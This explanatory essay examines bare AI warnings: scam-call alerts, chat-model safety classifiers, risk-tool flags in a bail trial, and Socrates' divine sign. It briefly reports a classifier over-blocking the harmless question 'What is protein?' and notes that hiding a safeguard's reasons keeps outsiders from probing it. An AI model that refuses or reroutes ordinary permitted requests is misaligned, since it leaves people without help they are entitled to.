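# Trust in AI warnings that give no reasons

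## What an unexplained warning is

An unexplained warning, or bare warning, is a signal that an action is wrong, risky or blocked, given without a reason. Fire bells and cockpit lights have long worked this way, and Socrates spoke of an inner voice, his divine sign, that held him back from actions without telling him why. AI systems have made such warnings part of ordinary life, on phones, in chat models and in software agents that carry out tasks for people. The person who gets one has to decide, often within seconds, whether to obey a judgment they cannot inspect.

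Majik B., an IT professional in Sunnyvale, California, took a call on his Pixel phone that seemed to come from his bank. The number looked right, the caller knew his name and address, and the story about a suspicious charge made sense. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, he stayed on the line longer than he normally would. Then the phone displayed a warning from Scam Detection, which monitors calls for speech patterns common in fraud. He hung up, checked his bank's app and found no fraudulent charge.

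Such a warning gives a person little information to check. Yadav (2024), in *Google's Pixel Phone App Introduces Real-Time AI Fraud Detection in Beta*, reported that the test version displayed "Suspicious activity detected", with a sound, a vibration and two buttons, "End call" and "Not a scam". Google had earlier demonstrated a fuller warning at its developer conference in May 2024. As described in AARP's *Google Uses AI to Detect Fraud and Scams on Android Phones*, the screen labelled a simulated call a likely scam and added, "Banks will never ask you to move your money to keep it safe." Anyone who reads that sentence can compare it with what the caller has just asked for. The shorter message offers nothing to compare, so the only way to test it is to look elsewhere, as Majik did. Google also picked his story, which ends well, and it cautions in a help page, *Use Scam Detection*, that the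 feature is not 100% accurate.

### What the warning does to the action

Warnings differ in how much of the decision they leave to the person, and the mildest only inform. For example, the phone still rings when an incoming call is labelled as spam, though by Google's own count people answered labelled calls 34% less often (*What comes next in the fight against unwanted phone calls?*, 2025).

Other warnings advise against the action, sometimes with a delay. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a warning that appears when someone opens a participating banking app while sharing the screen with an unknown caller. The phone warns of the danger, offers to end the call with one tap, and makes the person wait 30 seconds before continuing. The person can still choose to go ahead, but the pause removes the sense of urgency that the scam needs.

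A block takes the choice away from the user. Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* describes a system in which the phone checks with the bank's app whether an incoming call is genuine and hangs up automatically if the bank cannot confirm it.

When a system refuses a request, it withholds its own help, but the person can still seek that help elsewhere. Anthropic's chat model Fable 5 works alongside classifiers, which are models trained to separate permitted requests from suspect ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a biology classifier flags a request, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. The user can then edit the message and retry, or send it unchanged to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models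 in your conversation with Opus 5*.

In an approval request, a software agent asks a person to allow or refuse its next action. Unlike a spam label, the request holds up that action until the person answers.

These differences matter most when the system is wrong. A person can in principle overrule a mistaken label, but many don't get the chance. In one of Google's surveys, 31% of the Americans had missed an important call within three months because of a wrong spam label. A person can't overrule a mistaken block at all, so a system that blocks needs a way to appeal far more than one that informs.

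### What the warning leaves out

Safety researchers largely agree on what a full warning contains. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) lists four parts: a signal word such as DANGER, the nature of the hazard, the consequences of exposure, and instructions for avoiding it. *Helping Engineers Design NEAT Security Warnings* (Reeder, Kowalczyk and Shostack, 2011), written for software engineers at Microsoft, has a longer list: the source of the decision, the steps for making it well, the risk, the knowledge that only the user has, the available choices with a recommendation, and the evidence. By either standard, a warning that says only "Suspicious activity detected" provides little more than a signal word.

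Neither list includes the system's confidence or a route of appeal. A label on a drum of solvent needs neither, because the manufacturer knows what is in the drum. But a classifier's output is an estimate, and warnings from a classifier that is right half the time look the same on the screen as warnings from one that is right 99 times in 100.

A bare AI warning can therefore lack five things:

- **The reason.** Without it the receiver cannot tell whether the warning fits the case at hand.
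- **The evidence**, such as the phrase in the call that set the detector off. Without it there is nothing to check.
- **The confidence.** Strong and weak suspicions look alike.
- **The alternative.** A warning that rules an action out without saying what to do instead is a prohibition.
- **The way to appeal.** Without one, mistakes stand.

An explanation is anything added to a warning that tells the receiver why the AI gave it, whether a reason, the evidence, or the features that triggered it. A confidence figure or a suggested alternative may help a great deal, but neither is an explanation in this sense.

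A warning can leave something out without harm if the receiver can supply it. Wogalter and colleagues advise designers to drop any part that the rest of the warning makes obvious. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) went further and tested a voice assistant that omitted whatever the listener should already know. The 114 participants watched 24 changing readings on four simulated drones. A participant briefed to expect a failing battery on drone 3 might hear only "battery low". Participants understood these shortened alerts almost as reliably as full ones, and they caught more problems than participants whose assistant named every problem in full. But nobody had to work out why a low battery mattered. The missing detail was which drone was in trouble, and participants had learned that from the briefing, whereas Majik had no briefing about his caller.

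### Why the reason is missing

Some systems cannot give a reason. Anthropic's classifiers have to learn the difference between requests that are in scope and out of scope, and a learned classifier produces a verdict or a score, with no written rule behind it to display. A language model could write a reason afterwards, but that reason might not match what triggered the verdict.

In other cases the designer could show a reason but chooses not to, sometimes to save time or engineering effort. In the drone experiment, a full alert took 1.5 to 3 times as long to speak as a clipped one, and the next emergency was not delayed to allow for it. Reeder and colleagues first wrote 24 pages of advice on security warnings, with 68 items, and found that Microsoft's engineers had no time to read it. Google's scam warning may also belong here, since the 2024 demonstration displayed a reason, but that call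 was staged, so it is weak evidence that the phone could find the right reason on a real call.

Finally, a warning may give no reason because the reason would help someone do harm. Google expects scammers to use language models to write scripts that avoid known conversational patterns. If a warning included the suspicious phrase, they would know which line to rewrite. Anthropic faced the same problem with Fable 5's safeguards on frontier AI development, which were invisible at first. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* (June 2026), the company's developer account, ClaudeDevs, explained that outsiders can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be sturdier and takes longer to build. Anthropic then made these safeguards visible and promised to give a reason for each refusal to developers who use the model through its programming interface. It also bills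 for some requests that its classifiers stop before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the classifiers.

An invisible safeguard does not count as an unexplained warning, because the person never learns that there is anything to obey or dispute. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, makes the same distinction for the models' own refusals. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself if it judges that prudent, but it should be open about not helping.

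The receiver can't tell these causes apart, though they call for different remedies. A system that cannot give its reason needs a better method, or a track record good enough for people to trust its warnings without reasons. If the designer left the reason out, a redesign will fix it. If the reason is kept secret to protect people, the receiver may need someone who can see it, such as an auditor or an appeals desk. Buyers should ask which cause applies, since "for security reasons" is easy to write on a warning that nobody tried to explain.

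### Trust, compliance and reliance

Researchers on alarms and researchers on AI advice use overlapping words for how people respond. The table fixes one meaning for each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A person's attitude towards the system, as distinct from what the person does | A customer believes that the phone is good at spotting scams |
| Compliance | Acting as a warning says | The customer hangs up when the alert sounds |
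| Trust in silence | Going ahead because no warning came | The customer gives a caller the account number because the phone stayed quiet |
| Reliance | Acting on a system's output, whether a warning, a recommendation or silence | The customer does either of these things |
| Overreliance | Acting on a system's output when it is wrong | The customer hangs up on the real bank |
| Understanding | Being able to say why an action is wrong and to judge new cases without the system | The customer recognises the next scam on a phone that has no detector |

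The term "reliance" causes the most confusion. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Meyer's example is a cockpit system that alerts the pilot to ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. In the alarm researchers' sense of the words, the pilot complies by acting on an alert and relies by leaving the carburettor alone when there is no alert. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) also uses "reliance" to mean taking the absence of an alarm as a true sign that all is well.

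Researchers in human-computer interaction use "reliance" more broadly. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) say that people rely on an AI system when they adopt its advice, and over-rely when they accept advice that is wrong. Readers used to this sense can misread alarm research. When Drnec and colleagues report that frequent missed hazards reduce reliance, they mean that people check more often while the alarm is quiet, not that people stop taking the system's advice. Here "reliance" has the broad meaning, and "trust in silence" refers to the alarm researchers' narrow one, which is a behavior despite its name.

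People's trust in a system is a poor guide to how they behave. Drnec and colleagues cite people who reported high trust in an automated system but switched to manual control, and others who reported low trust but used a poor system anyway, particularly under heavy workload. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty change how much people rely on AI systems without changing how much they trust them. A survey showing that users trust a warning system therefore does not show whether they heed its warnings.

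Overreliance also refers to behavior. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains security holes. This is overreliance however the programmer feels about the tool. Understanding is harder to measure, and researchers seldom test it. Only four of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured it, and such measures are mostly self-ratings. The definition in the table requires more than a self-rating, since a person can feel that they understand a warning and still misjudge the next case.

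### How often the warning is right

Four quantities describe a warning system's record. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that the system flags, such as the share of scam calls that set off a scam detector. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The base rate is the share of all actions, flagged or not, that are harmful. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct.

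People easily confuse the hit rate with precision. A detector that flagged every call would have a perfect hit rate, yet most of its warnings would be wrong if most calls were honest. Designers can measure hits and false alarms on test cases, but a person who gets a warning needs to know the detector's precision, which also depends on how common scams are among the calls they receive.

Designers have a reason to accept false alarms, because they want to miss as few dangers as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a fail-safe approach in which designers set the threshold so low that the slightest deviation triggers an alarm, and most of the alarms are false. Designers of chat models do the same. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when a journalist asked Fable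 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026, the safeguards handed the question to a weaker model.

Vendors' figures often measure something other than the accuracy of warnings. Google reports that 49% of 400 surveyed users of the Scam Detection test version said the alert made them more cautious. This measures users' attitudes, and a detector that gave alerts at random could produce the same result if it frightened people.

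### The decisions, in order

The designer of a warning has to settle these points, each of which narrows the next:

1. **Whether to involve a person at all.** Reeder and colleagues put this first. Sometimes the system can take the safe course by itself, or the decision can wait.
2. **What the warning does:** inform, advise against, block or refuse.
3. **How readily it fires,** which trades missed harms against false alarms.
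4. **What it shows.** For anything left out, the designer should know whether the system cannot supply it, whether it was merely inconvenient, or whether it would help an attacker.
5. **What the receiver can do next.** Reeder and colleagues ask for steps that lead to the right decision both when there is an attack and when there is none.
6. **How to test it,** with real users as well as test cases.

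The receiver has less time and fewer facts:

1. **Can the action wait?** Majik lost nothing by hanging up, since a real bank would still have been there ten minutes later.
2. **How likely is the warning to be correct,** given the system's record and how common the danger is in this setting?
3. **Which mistake would cost more,** obeying a false alarm or ignoring a true one?
4. **Is there a check that does not depend on the system or on the suspect?** The bank's own app was one.
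5. **Comply, or go ahead?** If the system has blocked the action, the choice is between accepting the block and appealing.
6. **Was the warning right?** A receiver who finds out can report a false alarm, and has better grounds for answering the next one.

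## Working out how much a bare warning is worth

The worth of a bare warning depends on how often such warnings are right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A short calculation combines the two. The numbers in the worked examples are invented for illustration.

### From hit rate to precision

Suppose a warning system monitors 1,000 actions that people take, and 20 of them are harmful, a base rate of 2%. The system has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it flags 18 of the 20 harmful actions and 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

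| | Warning | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 warnings, 18 are right, a precision of 27%. The system catches nine in ten harmful actions, but nearly three in four of its warnings are wrong because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. The absence of a warning is more reliable, since only 2 of the 933 unflagged actions are harmful. That is a risk of 0.2%, about a tenth of the risk without the system.

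Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer for any set of rates:

precision = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)]

The calculation is easier in odds: the odds of harm after a warning are the starting odds multiplied by the hit rate over the false-alarm rate, which is 18 here. A warning therefore raises the odds from 1:49 to 18:49. The factor of 18 is a property of the detector, but the starting odds depend on where it is used. The same detector would have a precision of 67% if one action in ten were harmful, and under 2% if one in 1,000 were. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) states the general condition that precision collapses once the expected number of innocent people flagged far exceeds the expected number of true targets flagged.

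In 2000 Stefan Axelsson argued that a system for detecting intruders on a computer network needs a very low false-alarm rate because attacks are rare. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still flagged around one harmless event in 100, and very few reached one in 1,000. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also flags 1% of harmless events, about 1% of its warnings are correct.

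Buyers should therefore look at the false-alarm rate first when the harm is rare. In the worked example, a perfect hit rate would raise precision only from 27% to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to 65%.

### When to obey

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth obeying. Someone who obeys all 67 warnings avoids 18 harms and needlessly gives up 49 harmless actions. Obeying is worthwhile if each harm is more than about 2.7 times (49 ÷ 18) as bad as giving up a harmless action. For any warning, this multiple is the share of warnings that are false divided by the share that are true.

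If a phone alert about scams has this precision, and hanging up on the real bank wastes ten minutes, the customer should hang up whenever a successful scam would cause more than 27 minutes' worth of trouble, as almost any scam would. An alert with the same precision may not be worth obeying if that means cancelling an operation or missing a flight.

When the system gives no warning, 931 actions are harmless for every 2 that are harmful, so a person should still hold back if the harm would be more than about 466 times as bad as abstaining. The system can therefore change a sensible person's decision only when the harm would be between 2.7 and about 466 times as bad as abstaining.

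Within that range, the value of the warnings can be calculated. Suppose a needless abstention is a loss of one unit and a harm is a loss of four. Without the system, the best policy is to go ahead every time, which loses 80 units per 1,000 actions. Obeying the system reduces the loss to 57 units, with 8 from the two missed harms and 49 from the false alarms. The warnings are therefore worth 23 units, which is the most that anyone with these losses should pay for them. If a harm is a loss of ten units, the warnings are worth 131.

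The receiver can often also check the warning before deciding. At a ratio of four, obeying a warning wastes 0.73 units on average, so a conclusive check is worth making if it uses less than that, as looking at the bank's own app usually does.

### Where the designer sets the threshold

Many detectors compute a score, and the designer chooses how high the score must be before a warning appears. The table compares three illustrative settings of one detector over the same 1,000 actions.

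| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harms missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 1% | 6 | 10 | 59% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Sensitive | 95% | 15% | 1 | 147 | 11% |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one catches four more harms and adds 39 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a harm is more than about ten times as bad as a needless abstention. Moving to the sensitive setting catches one more harm and adds 98 more false alarms, so a harm would have to be more than 98 times as bad. Designers who favour a fail-safe setting are in effect assuming a ratio of about that size. They are also assuming that people will keep obeying the warnings, although compliance tends to fall after repeated false alarms.

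At a ratio of four, the strict setting is the best of the three. But a person who gets a warning at the middle setting is right to obey it, since four is more than 2.7. The 67 warnings include 24 strong ones that the strict setting would also have given and 43 weak ones that are rarely right. They all look the same on the screen, so the receiver has to obey all of them or none. If each warning showed a confidence level, receivers could use their own ratio to decide which ones to obey.

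*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* finds that precision may level off as the threshold gets stricter, because the system also starts to miss true targets. Precision approaches 100% only as the number of flags approaches zero.

### What an explanation is worth

We now add an explanation to each of the 67 warnings at the middle setting. We assume it lets people recognise and dismiss 60% of the false alarms but also leads them to dismiss 10% of the true warnings. These percentages are also illustrative, and the real ones have to come from experiments on explanations.

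People now dismiss about 29 of the 49 false alarms and about 2 of the 18 true warnings. Of the warnings they still obey, 45% are right. At a ratio of four, the explanation reduces the total loss from 57 units to about 35. It is still worthwhile after counting reading time if the time spent on each warning is a smaller loss than a third of a needless abstention.

For each true warning that people wrongly dismiss, they avoid about 16 needless abstentions (29.4 against 1.8). They therefore do better to obey the bare warning once the harm is more than about 16 times as bad as a needless abstention. At a ratio of 20, the explanation leaves them about 7 units worse off per 1,000 actions.

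An explanation can also make a warning worth following when people would otherwise be right to ignore it. If a harm is only twice as bad as a needless abstention, obeying the bare warnings is a mistake. With explanations, the warnings that hold up under scrutiny are worth following whenever the harm is more than about 1.2 times as bad.

So the case for explaining a warning is strongest when ignoring a true warning and heeding a false one would both do moderate harm. When ignoring a true warning would be catastrophic, giving people a reason they can argue with can do damage, unless it very rarely leads them to dismiss a true warning.

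### Checking a track record

The receiver of a bare warning seldom knows the system's precision and has to estimate it from past warnings. A short record without errors is weak evidence of high precision. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a simple rule for complications they had not yet seen. After *n* cases without a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. After 30 checked warnings without an error, the upper limit for the share of false warnings is therefore still about 10%. If a system is wrong one time in ten, there is about a 4% chance that 30 checks will find no errors. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 checks without an error.

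The 10% is an upper limit, however, and a poor best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such limits can backfire when people use them as estimates in later decisions. Someone who assumes a false share of 10% to be safe will obey less readily than the evidence supports, which is risky if the danger is real. A Bayesian estimate instead combines the 30 checks with what the person knew beforehand. Starting from the assumption that every false share is equally likely gives an estimate of about 3%. Another standard starting point that is meant to be neutral gives 1.6%. Because these estimates differ, it is better to start from real knowledge, such as the record of similar detectors.

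A detector with a good record in one setting can also be much less reliable in another. Suppose a vendor tests the detector from the worked example on a sample in which half the actions are harmful. There, 95% of its warnings are correct, and it has about a one-in-five chance of giving 30 correct warnings in a row. In ordinary use, where 2% of actions are harmful, still only 27% of its warnings are correct.

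Checking warnings doesn't show how risky the actions are that the AI doesn't flag. To show with the same confidence that the risk of harm from an unflagged action is below 0.2%, someone would have to follow 1,500 unflagged actions and find no harm in any of them.

### When obeying hides the answer

Majik could ring his bank and learn whether the alert was right. Many people who obey a warning never find out, because they didn't take the action that would have shown them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

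People tend to ignore the warnings that look weakest, so studying only the ignored warnings can make warnings seem less reliable than they are. Suppose people override 20 of the 67 warnings in the worked example, and one of those 20 actions turns out to be harmful. Those 20 cases suggest a precision of 5%, but the precision across all 67 warnings is 27%.

One remedy is a shadow trial, in which the system records its warnings without showing them to anyone. People act as they otherwise would, and the testers later count how many of the hidden warnings were right. This measures the detector but not how people respond to it, and it is unacceptable where someone could be seriously harmed while the warnings stay hidden. Designers can instead run the system on old cases whose outcomes they know.

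The other remedy is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the warnings. When the stakes are low, a company might withhold one warning in ten at random. With the detector from the worked example, it would need about 4,500 actions to collect 30 withheld warnings, and could then check each one against what happened.

### The pretrial risk study

In some settings, such as courts, even a shadow trial leaves gaps, because people act on their own suspicions whether or not they see a warning. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at an arrested person's first hearing whether to set cash bail, which the person must deposit to be released. A risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It also gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A local formula turns these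 results into a recommendation. For a judge, complying with a warning means setting cash bail.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly assigned cases so that judges received the tool's printout in half of them. The printout also included the person's criminal history, so it was more than a bare warning, but the same outcomes are missing. If a judge sets bail, nobody can see what the person would have done without bail.

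*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) covered the first year's 2,262 arrests. The violence flag appeared in about 18% of cases. Judges released 43% of flagged people without cash bail when they had the printout, and 57% when they did not. The difference may come from the criminal history on the same page rather than the flag, because one of the court's commissioners said he paid the flag little attention.

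The base rate limits how often such a flag can be right. In their preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial and found that 5% were followed by a violent rearrest. If 18% of people are flagged and 5% are later rearrested for violence, even a flag that caught every one of them would be right only about 28% of the time.

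To judge whether the printout improved decisions, the researchers needed to count two errors: releasing a person who is then rearrested, and setting bail for a person who would have stayed out of trouble. Only the first can be observed. In the published version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the change in the second. Chance decided which cases came with a printout, so the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble is the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. Each of those people was either correctly released or needlessly given bail, so any fall in correct releases means an equal rise in needless bail.

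Suppose judges correctly release 600 people in 1,000 without the printout and 580 with it. Then 20 more people in 1,000 face needless bail when the judge has the printout, although the total number who face it remains unknown. The method works only if the printout affects people solely through the judge's decision, which is why the people under arrest did not know whether the judge had one.

With the printout, judges agreed with the tool's recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often, but neither kind of error changed significantly.

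The researchers also asked how the tool would have done on its own. No group in the trial left the decision to it, so they could only calculate a range for its performance. Replacing the judge with the tool changes nothing when the two agree, and when the judge releases someone for whom the tool recommended bail, the researchers can see what happened. The uncertainty comes from cases where the judge set bail against the tool's advice, which made up 9.4% of the cases without a printout. Even so, the tool alone would have set bail needlessly more often than the judges did. The same method can test a system that no court has used. The researchers gave the tool's inputs to Llama3, an open-weight language model long since overtaken by newer ones, and it was also harsher than the judges.

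Whether the increase in needless bail is acceptable depends on how bad it is compared with a new arrest, as in the obedience rule. For new crimes of any kind, the judges' own decisions were preferable if needless bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. For violent crime, the threshold in the preprint was 0.35, so the judges' decisions were preferable unless a violent rearrest was more than about 2.9 times as bad as needless bail. Below these thresholds, the data could not show which decisions were better. The tool alone was not preferable at any ratio the researchers tried, from 1:100 to 100:1.

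Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for the cases in which a judge should follow the tool. Their rule overrode the judge only where the tool would do better even if the hidden outcomes were as unfavourable to it as possible. Under this rule, the recommendation was worth following only when the violence flag appeared together with fairly high scores for missing court and for new crime. The gain was tiny, a fall of 0.004 in the worst-case difference in error rates. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases.

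### Harm that obeying would not prevent

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The printout moved judges' decisions modestly towards its recommendations, but 28% of people were rearrested when judges had it and 27% when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. They suggest it is likely, though neither is certain, that the tool sorted people poorly by risk and that bail did little to deter anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released without bail but not if the judge set it.

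In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) build on this distinction by sorting people into four groups, based on whether they would be rearrested under each decision. "Safe" people would not be rearrested either way, and "hopeless" people would be rearrested either way. Bail prevents a rearrest in "preventable" cases and causes one in "backlash" cases. A risk score predicts only what happens after release, so it cannot distinguish a preventable case from a hopeless one.

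Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so Imai and colleagues need a stronger assumption than the Dane County analysis did. They use a second randomised trial, in Utah, where judges decide from written files without a live hearing. The researchers obtained the same files, including the police officers' sworn statements, and assume that, among people whose files look alike, the judge's decision is unrelated to how each person would behave. This lets them compare the judges' decisions with the tool's while counting bail that achieves nothing as a harm.

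The obedience rule needs the same correction, since "harm avoided" covers only the harm that obeying would prevent. The correction is small for a scam call, because hanging up ends the scam. Suppose, though, that in the worked example obeying prevents the harm in only 9 of the 18 cases where the warning is right. Abstaining is then wasted in the other 9 cases as well as in the 49 false alarms, so obeying is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds about 6.4 times the loss from abstaining, up from 2.7.

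## Socrates' divine sign as a test case for obeying without reasons

All his life, Socrates obeyed a divine sign that warned him without giving reasons, and he had no hit rate or false-alarm rate to judge it by. He was an Athenian philosopher who questioned people about how to live, until a jury sentenced him to death in 399 BC for impiety and corrupting the young. He wrote nothing, so almost everything we know about the sign comes from his followers Plato and Xenophon. Scholars still disagree about whether a man so committed to argument could reasonably obey it.

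### The evidence

In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates describes the sign to the jury as a sort of voice that he has had since childhood, which always holds him back from something he is about to do and never urges him forward (31d). He later says that it comes often, even over small matters, and that it has stopped him in the middle of speaking (40a–b). Plato's other dialogues add a few specific cases.

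| Passage | What the sign stopped | The reason Socrates found |
|---|---|---|
| *Apology* 31c–32a | Going into politics | He would have died long ago and done nobody any good |
| *Phaedrus* 242b–c | Crossing a stream | He had just made a speech that insulted Love, a god |
| *Euthydemus* 272e | Getting up to leave a gymnasium | None, but two teachers of argument then came in and a long conversation began |
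| *Theaetetus* 151a | Taking back some former students | None, but the ones he did take back made progress |

At *Republic* 496c Socrates mentions the sign in passing and says that few people, or none, had one before him.

Socrates explains his obedience to the sign most fully where it demanded the most of him. He gives no reason for sitting down again in the gymnasium, which was no sacrifice. But he explains to the jury at length why he stayed out of politics. That choice shaped his whole life, in a city whose leading statesman, Pericles, had called men who took no part in politics good for nothing. McPherran (2005), in *Introducing a New God*, thinks Socrates felt obliged to give a reasoned account when the sign warned him against something people ordinarily thought just or prudent.

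In Xenophon's account, the sign also gives Socrates positive recommendations, and he advises his friends what to do as well as what to avoid. Those who followed the advice prospered, and those who ignored it regretted it. Vlastos, in *Socrates' Daimonion*, considers Plato the more reliable witness. McPherran draws on both, but he is suspicious of how conventional Xenophon's portrait is, because Xenophon was trying to clear Socrates of impiety. The choice of source affects the argument about obedience, since Plato never says what happened to anyone who disobeyed.

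### The puzzle

In the *Crito*, an old friend visits Socrates in prison and urges him to escape. Socrates answers, at 46b, that he has always been the sort of man who is persuaded only by the argument that seems best to him when he reasons. This is hard to square with the sign. Three claims about him all have support in Plato, and they seem unable to be true together:

1. Socrates acts only on the argument that seems best to him.
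2. He stops whenever the sign comes.
3. The sign gives him no argument.

Socrates shows no awareness of a conflict between his questioning and his obedience to the sign. In *Rationalizing Socrates' daimonion*, Ehli (2018) stresses that Socrates, though a relentless questioner, defers to the sign completely and never questions its divine origin or its authority to guide him.

### Whether reason has the last word

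Vlastos preserves the *Crito* principle by arguing that the god only sends the sign, and that Socrates has to work out for himself what it means and may get it wrong. Vlastos's best evidence is a dream, which he discusses in *Socratic Piety* (1990).

Socrates says in the *Phaedo* that for years a dream had told him to "make music". He took this to mean philosophy, the highest kind of music. In prison he thought the dream might mean music in the ordinary sense, so he began writing verse to be safe. Vlastos argues that if Socrates could misread a dream for years, he could misread the sign too.

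Vlastos then sorts Plato's cases into two kinds. In some, such as politics, Socrates has grounds that would have persuaded him without the sign. In others, such as the gymnasium, he acts on a hunch, a strong impression he cannot yet put into words. In both kinds, he never lets the sign overrule a conclusion he has reached by reasoning. Vlastos contrasts Socrates with Abraham, who was ready to kill his son because God told him to. Socrates believed that a god can only be good, so he would have dismissed such a command as his own fancy.

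Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith, Vlastos's main opponents, reply that the sign did overrule Socrates, because it stopped him each time he had resolved to enter politics. Vlastos answers that Plato mentions no such resolution. A warning could help someone who has not yet decided, such as a person who has lain awake all night tempted by a job with double the pay and is close to accepting it by morning.

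The wording of the *Apology* better supports Vlastos's side of this exchange. But Plato also never shows Socrates rejecting a warning because his reason disagreed, so the comparison with Abraham is about what Socrates would have done. Xenophon comes closer to showing a real conflict between the sign and reason. In his account, the sign stops Socrates from preparing his defence, which would seem a sensible plan for a man on trial for his life.

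The appeal to interpretation also suits dreams better than it suits the sign. A dream about music has to be puzzled out, but when the sign comes as Socrates is halfway out of his seat, he knows well enough what to stop doing, even though he doesn't know why. McPherran makes the point that a warning must need little or no interpretation if it has to work at once.

The idea that the sign was a hunch fits the *Phaedrus*, where Socrates says that his speech about Love troubled him even while he was giving it. It fits the *Euthydemus* poorly, because he had no way of sensing that two strangers were about to walk in. Roslyn Weiss's view that the voice came from Socrates' own half-conscious beliefs has the same difficulty. *Socrates' Divine Sign* (2006), a review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, adds that on her view Socrates must constantly be about to act against his own convictions, since he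 hears the voice so often.

### Whether a track record is enough

Brickhouse and Smith defend obedience directly. Hauptli (2023), in *Socrates*, quotes the main passages from their books, and with their later essay they yield an argument in four steps:

1. In the *Crito*, Socrates is contrasting the opinion of the many with the judgment of someone who knows. He is not ruling out divine signs.
2. He thinks human wisdom is worth little and the god is truly wise, so a warning from the god is more dependable than his own reasoning.
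3. The arrival of the sign is therefore itself a reason to stop, and a better one than whatever reason he had for going ahead.
4. He is entitled to treat it as dependable because of long experience with it.

The third step removes the puzzle by giving Socrates an argument for obeying the sign. He can reason that the sign has come, that he should not do what it opposes, and that he should therefore stop. The reviewer of *Reason and Religion in Socratic Philosophy* in BMCR (2002) finds this the weakest part of the case and thinks it should have rested on the first step. But the first step shows only that the *Crito* does not forbid obedience, not that obedience is reasonable.

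C. D. C. Reeve grounded the sign's authority in Socrates' reasoned beliefs about the gods. Brickhouse and Smith object that Socrates had the sign as a child, long before he could have argued for any such beliefs. On their account, his trust becomes reasonable as the warnings accumulate and prove sound, even though he cannot explain how they work.

Brickhouse and Smith defend only a narrow trust in the sign. When it comes, Socrates is certain that he must not go on. He obeys without knowing which part of the act is wrong, which circumstances make it wrong or why, or what good and evil are. Brickhouse and Smith conclude that the sign could never make him wise.

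It is also unclear how Socrates could have checked the sign's record. Brickhouse and Smith (1986) note in *'The Divine Sign Did Not Oppose Me'* that we know of no case in which he ignored a warning, so there is no reason to think he learned its value by trial and error. Like anyone who always obeys, he never saw what would have happened if he hadn't. He could notice that things went well after he obeyed, as when he stayed in the gymnasium and met someone interesting, but a talkative man would often meet interesting people there without a sign. A reason found afterwards, as in the *Phaedrus*, is better evidence, although someone who is sure that a reason exists will usually find one. The strongest evidence would be what happened to people who disobeyed, and for that we depend on Xenophon and on the *Theages*, a dialogue that most scholars think Plato did not write.

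McPherran thinks Socrates trusts the sign partly because it has never failed him and partly because a wise and good god would not deceive him. But McPherran also suggests that Socrates may have inferred from the warnings' accuracy that they came from a god. If so, their divine source cannot add much to the evidence that they are accurate. McPherran does not claim that these reasons give certainty, and he thinks Socrates had to confirm his signs by reason whenever he could. Otherwise Socrates would have had no answer if Euthyphro, a self-declared religious expert who was prosecuting his own father, had said that a divine sign told him to do it.

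Senn (2012), in *Socratic Philosophy, Rationalism, and "Obedience"*, points out that the first time the sign came, Socrates had no track record to go on, so obeying it then would have broken the *Crito* principle. One could answer that his obedience began as a childhood habit and may have become justified trust when he was an adult, but then "always" in the *Crito* can cover only his adult life.

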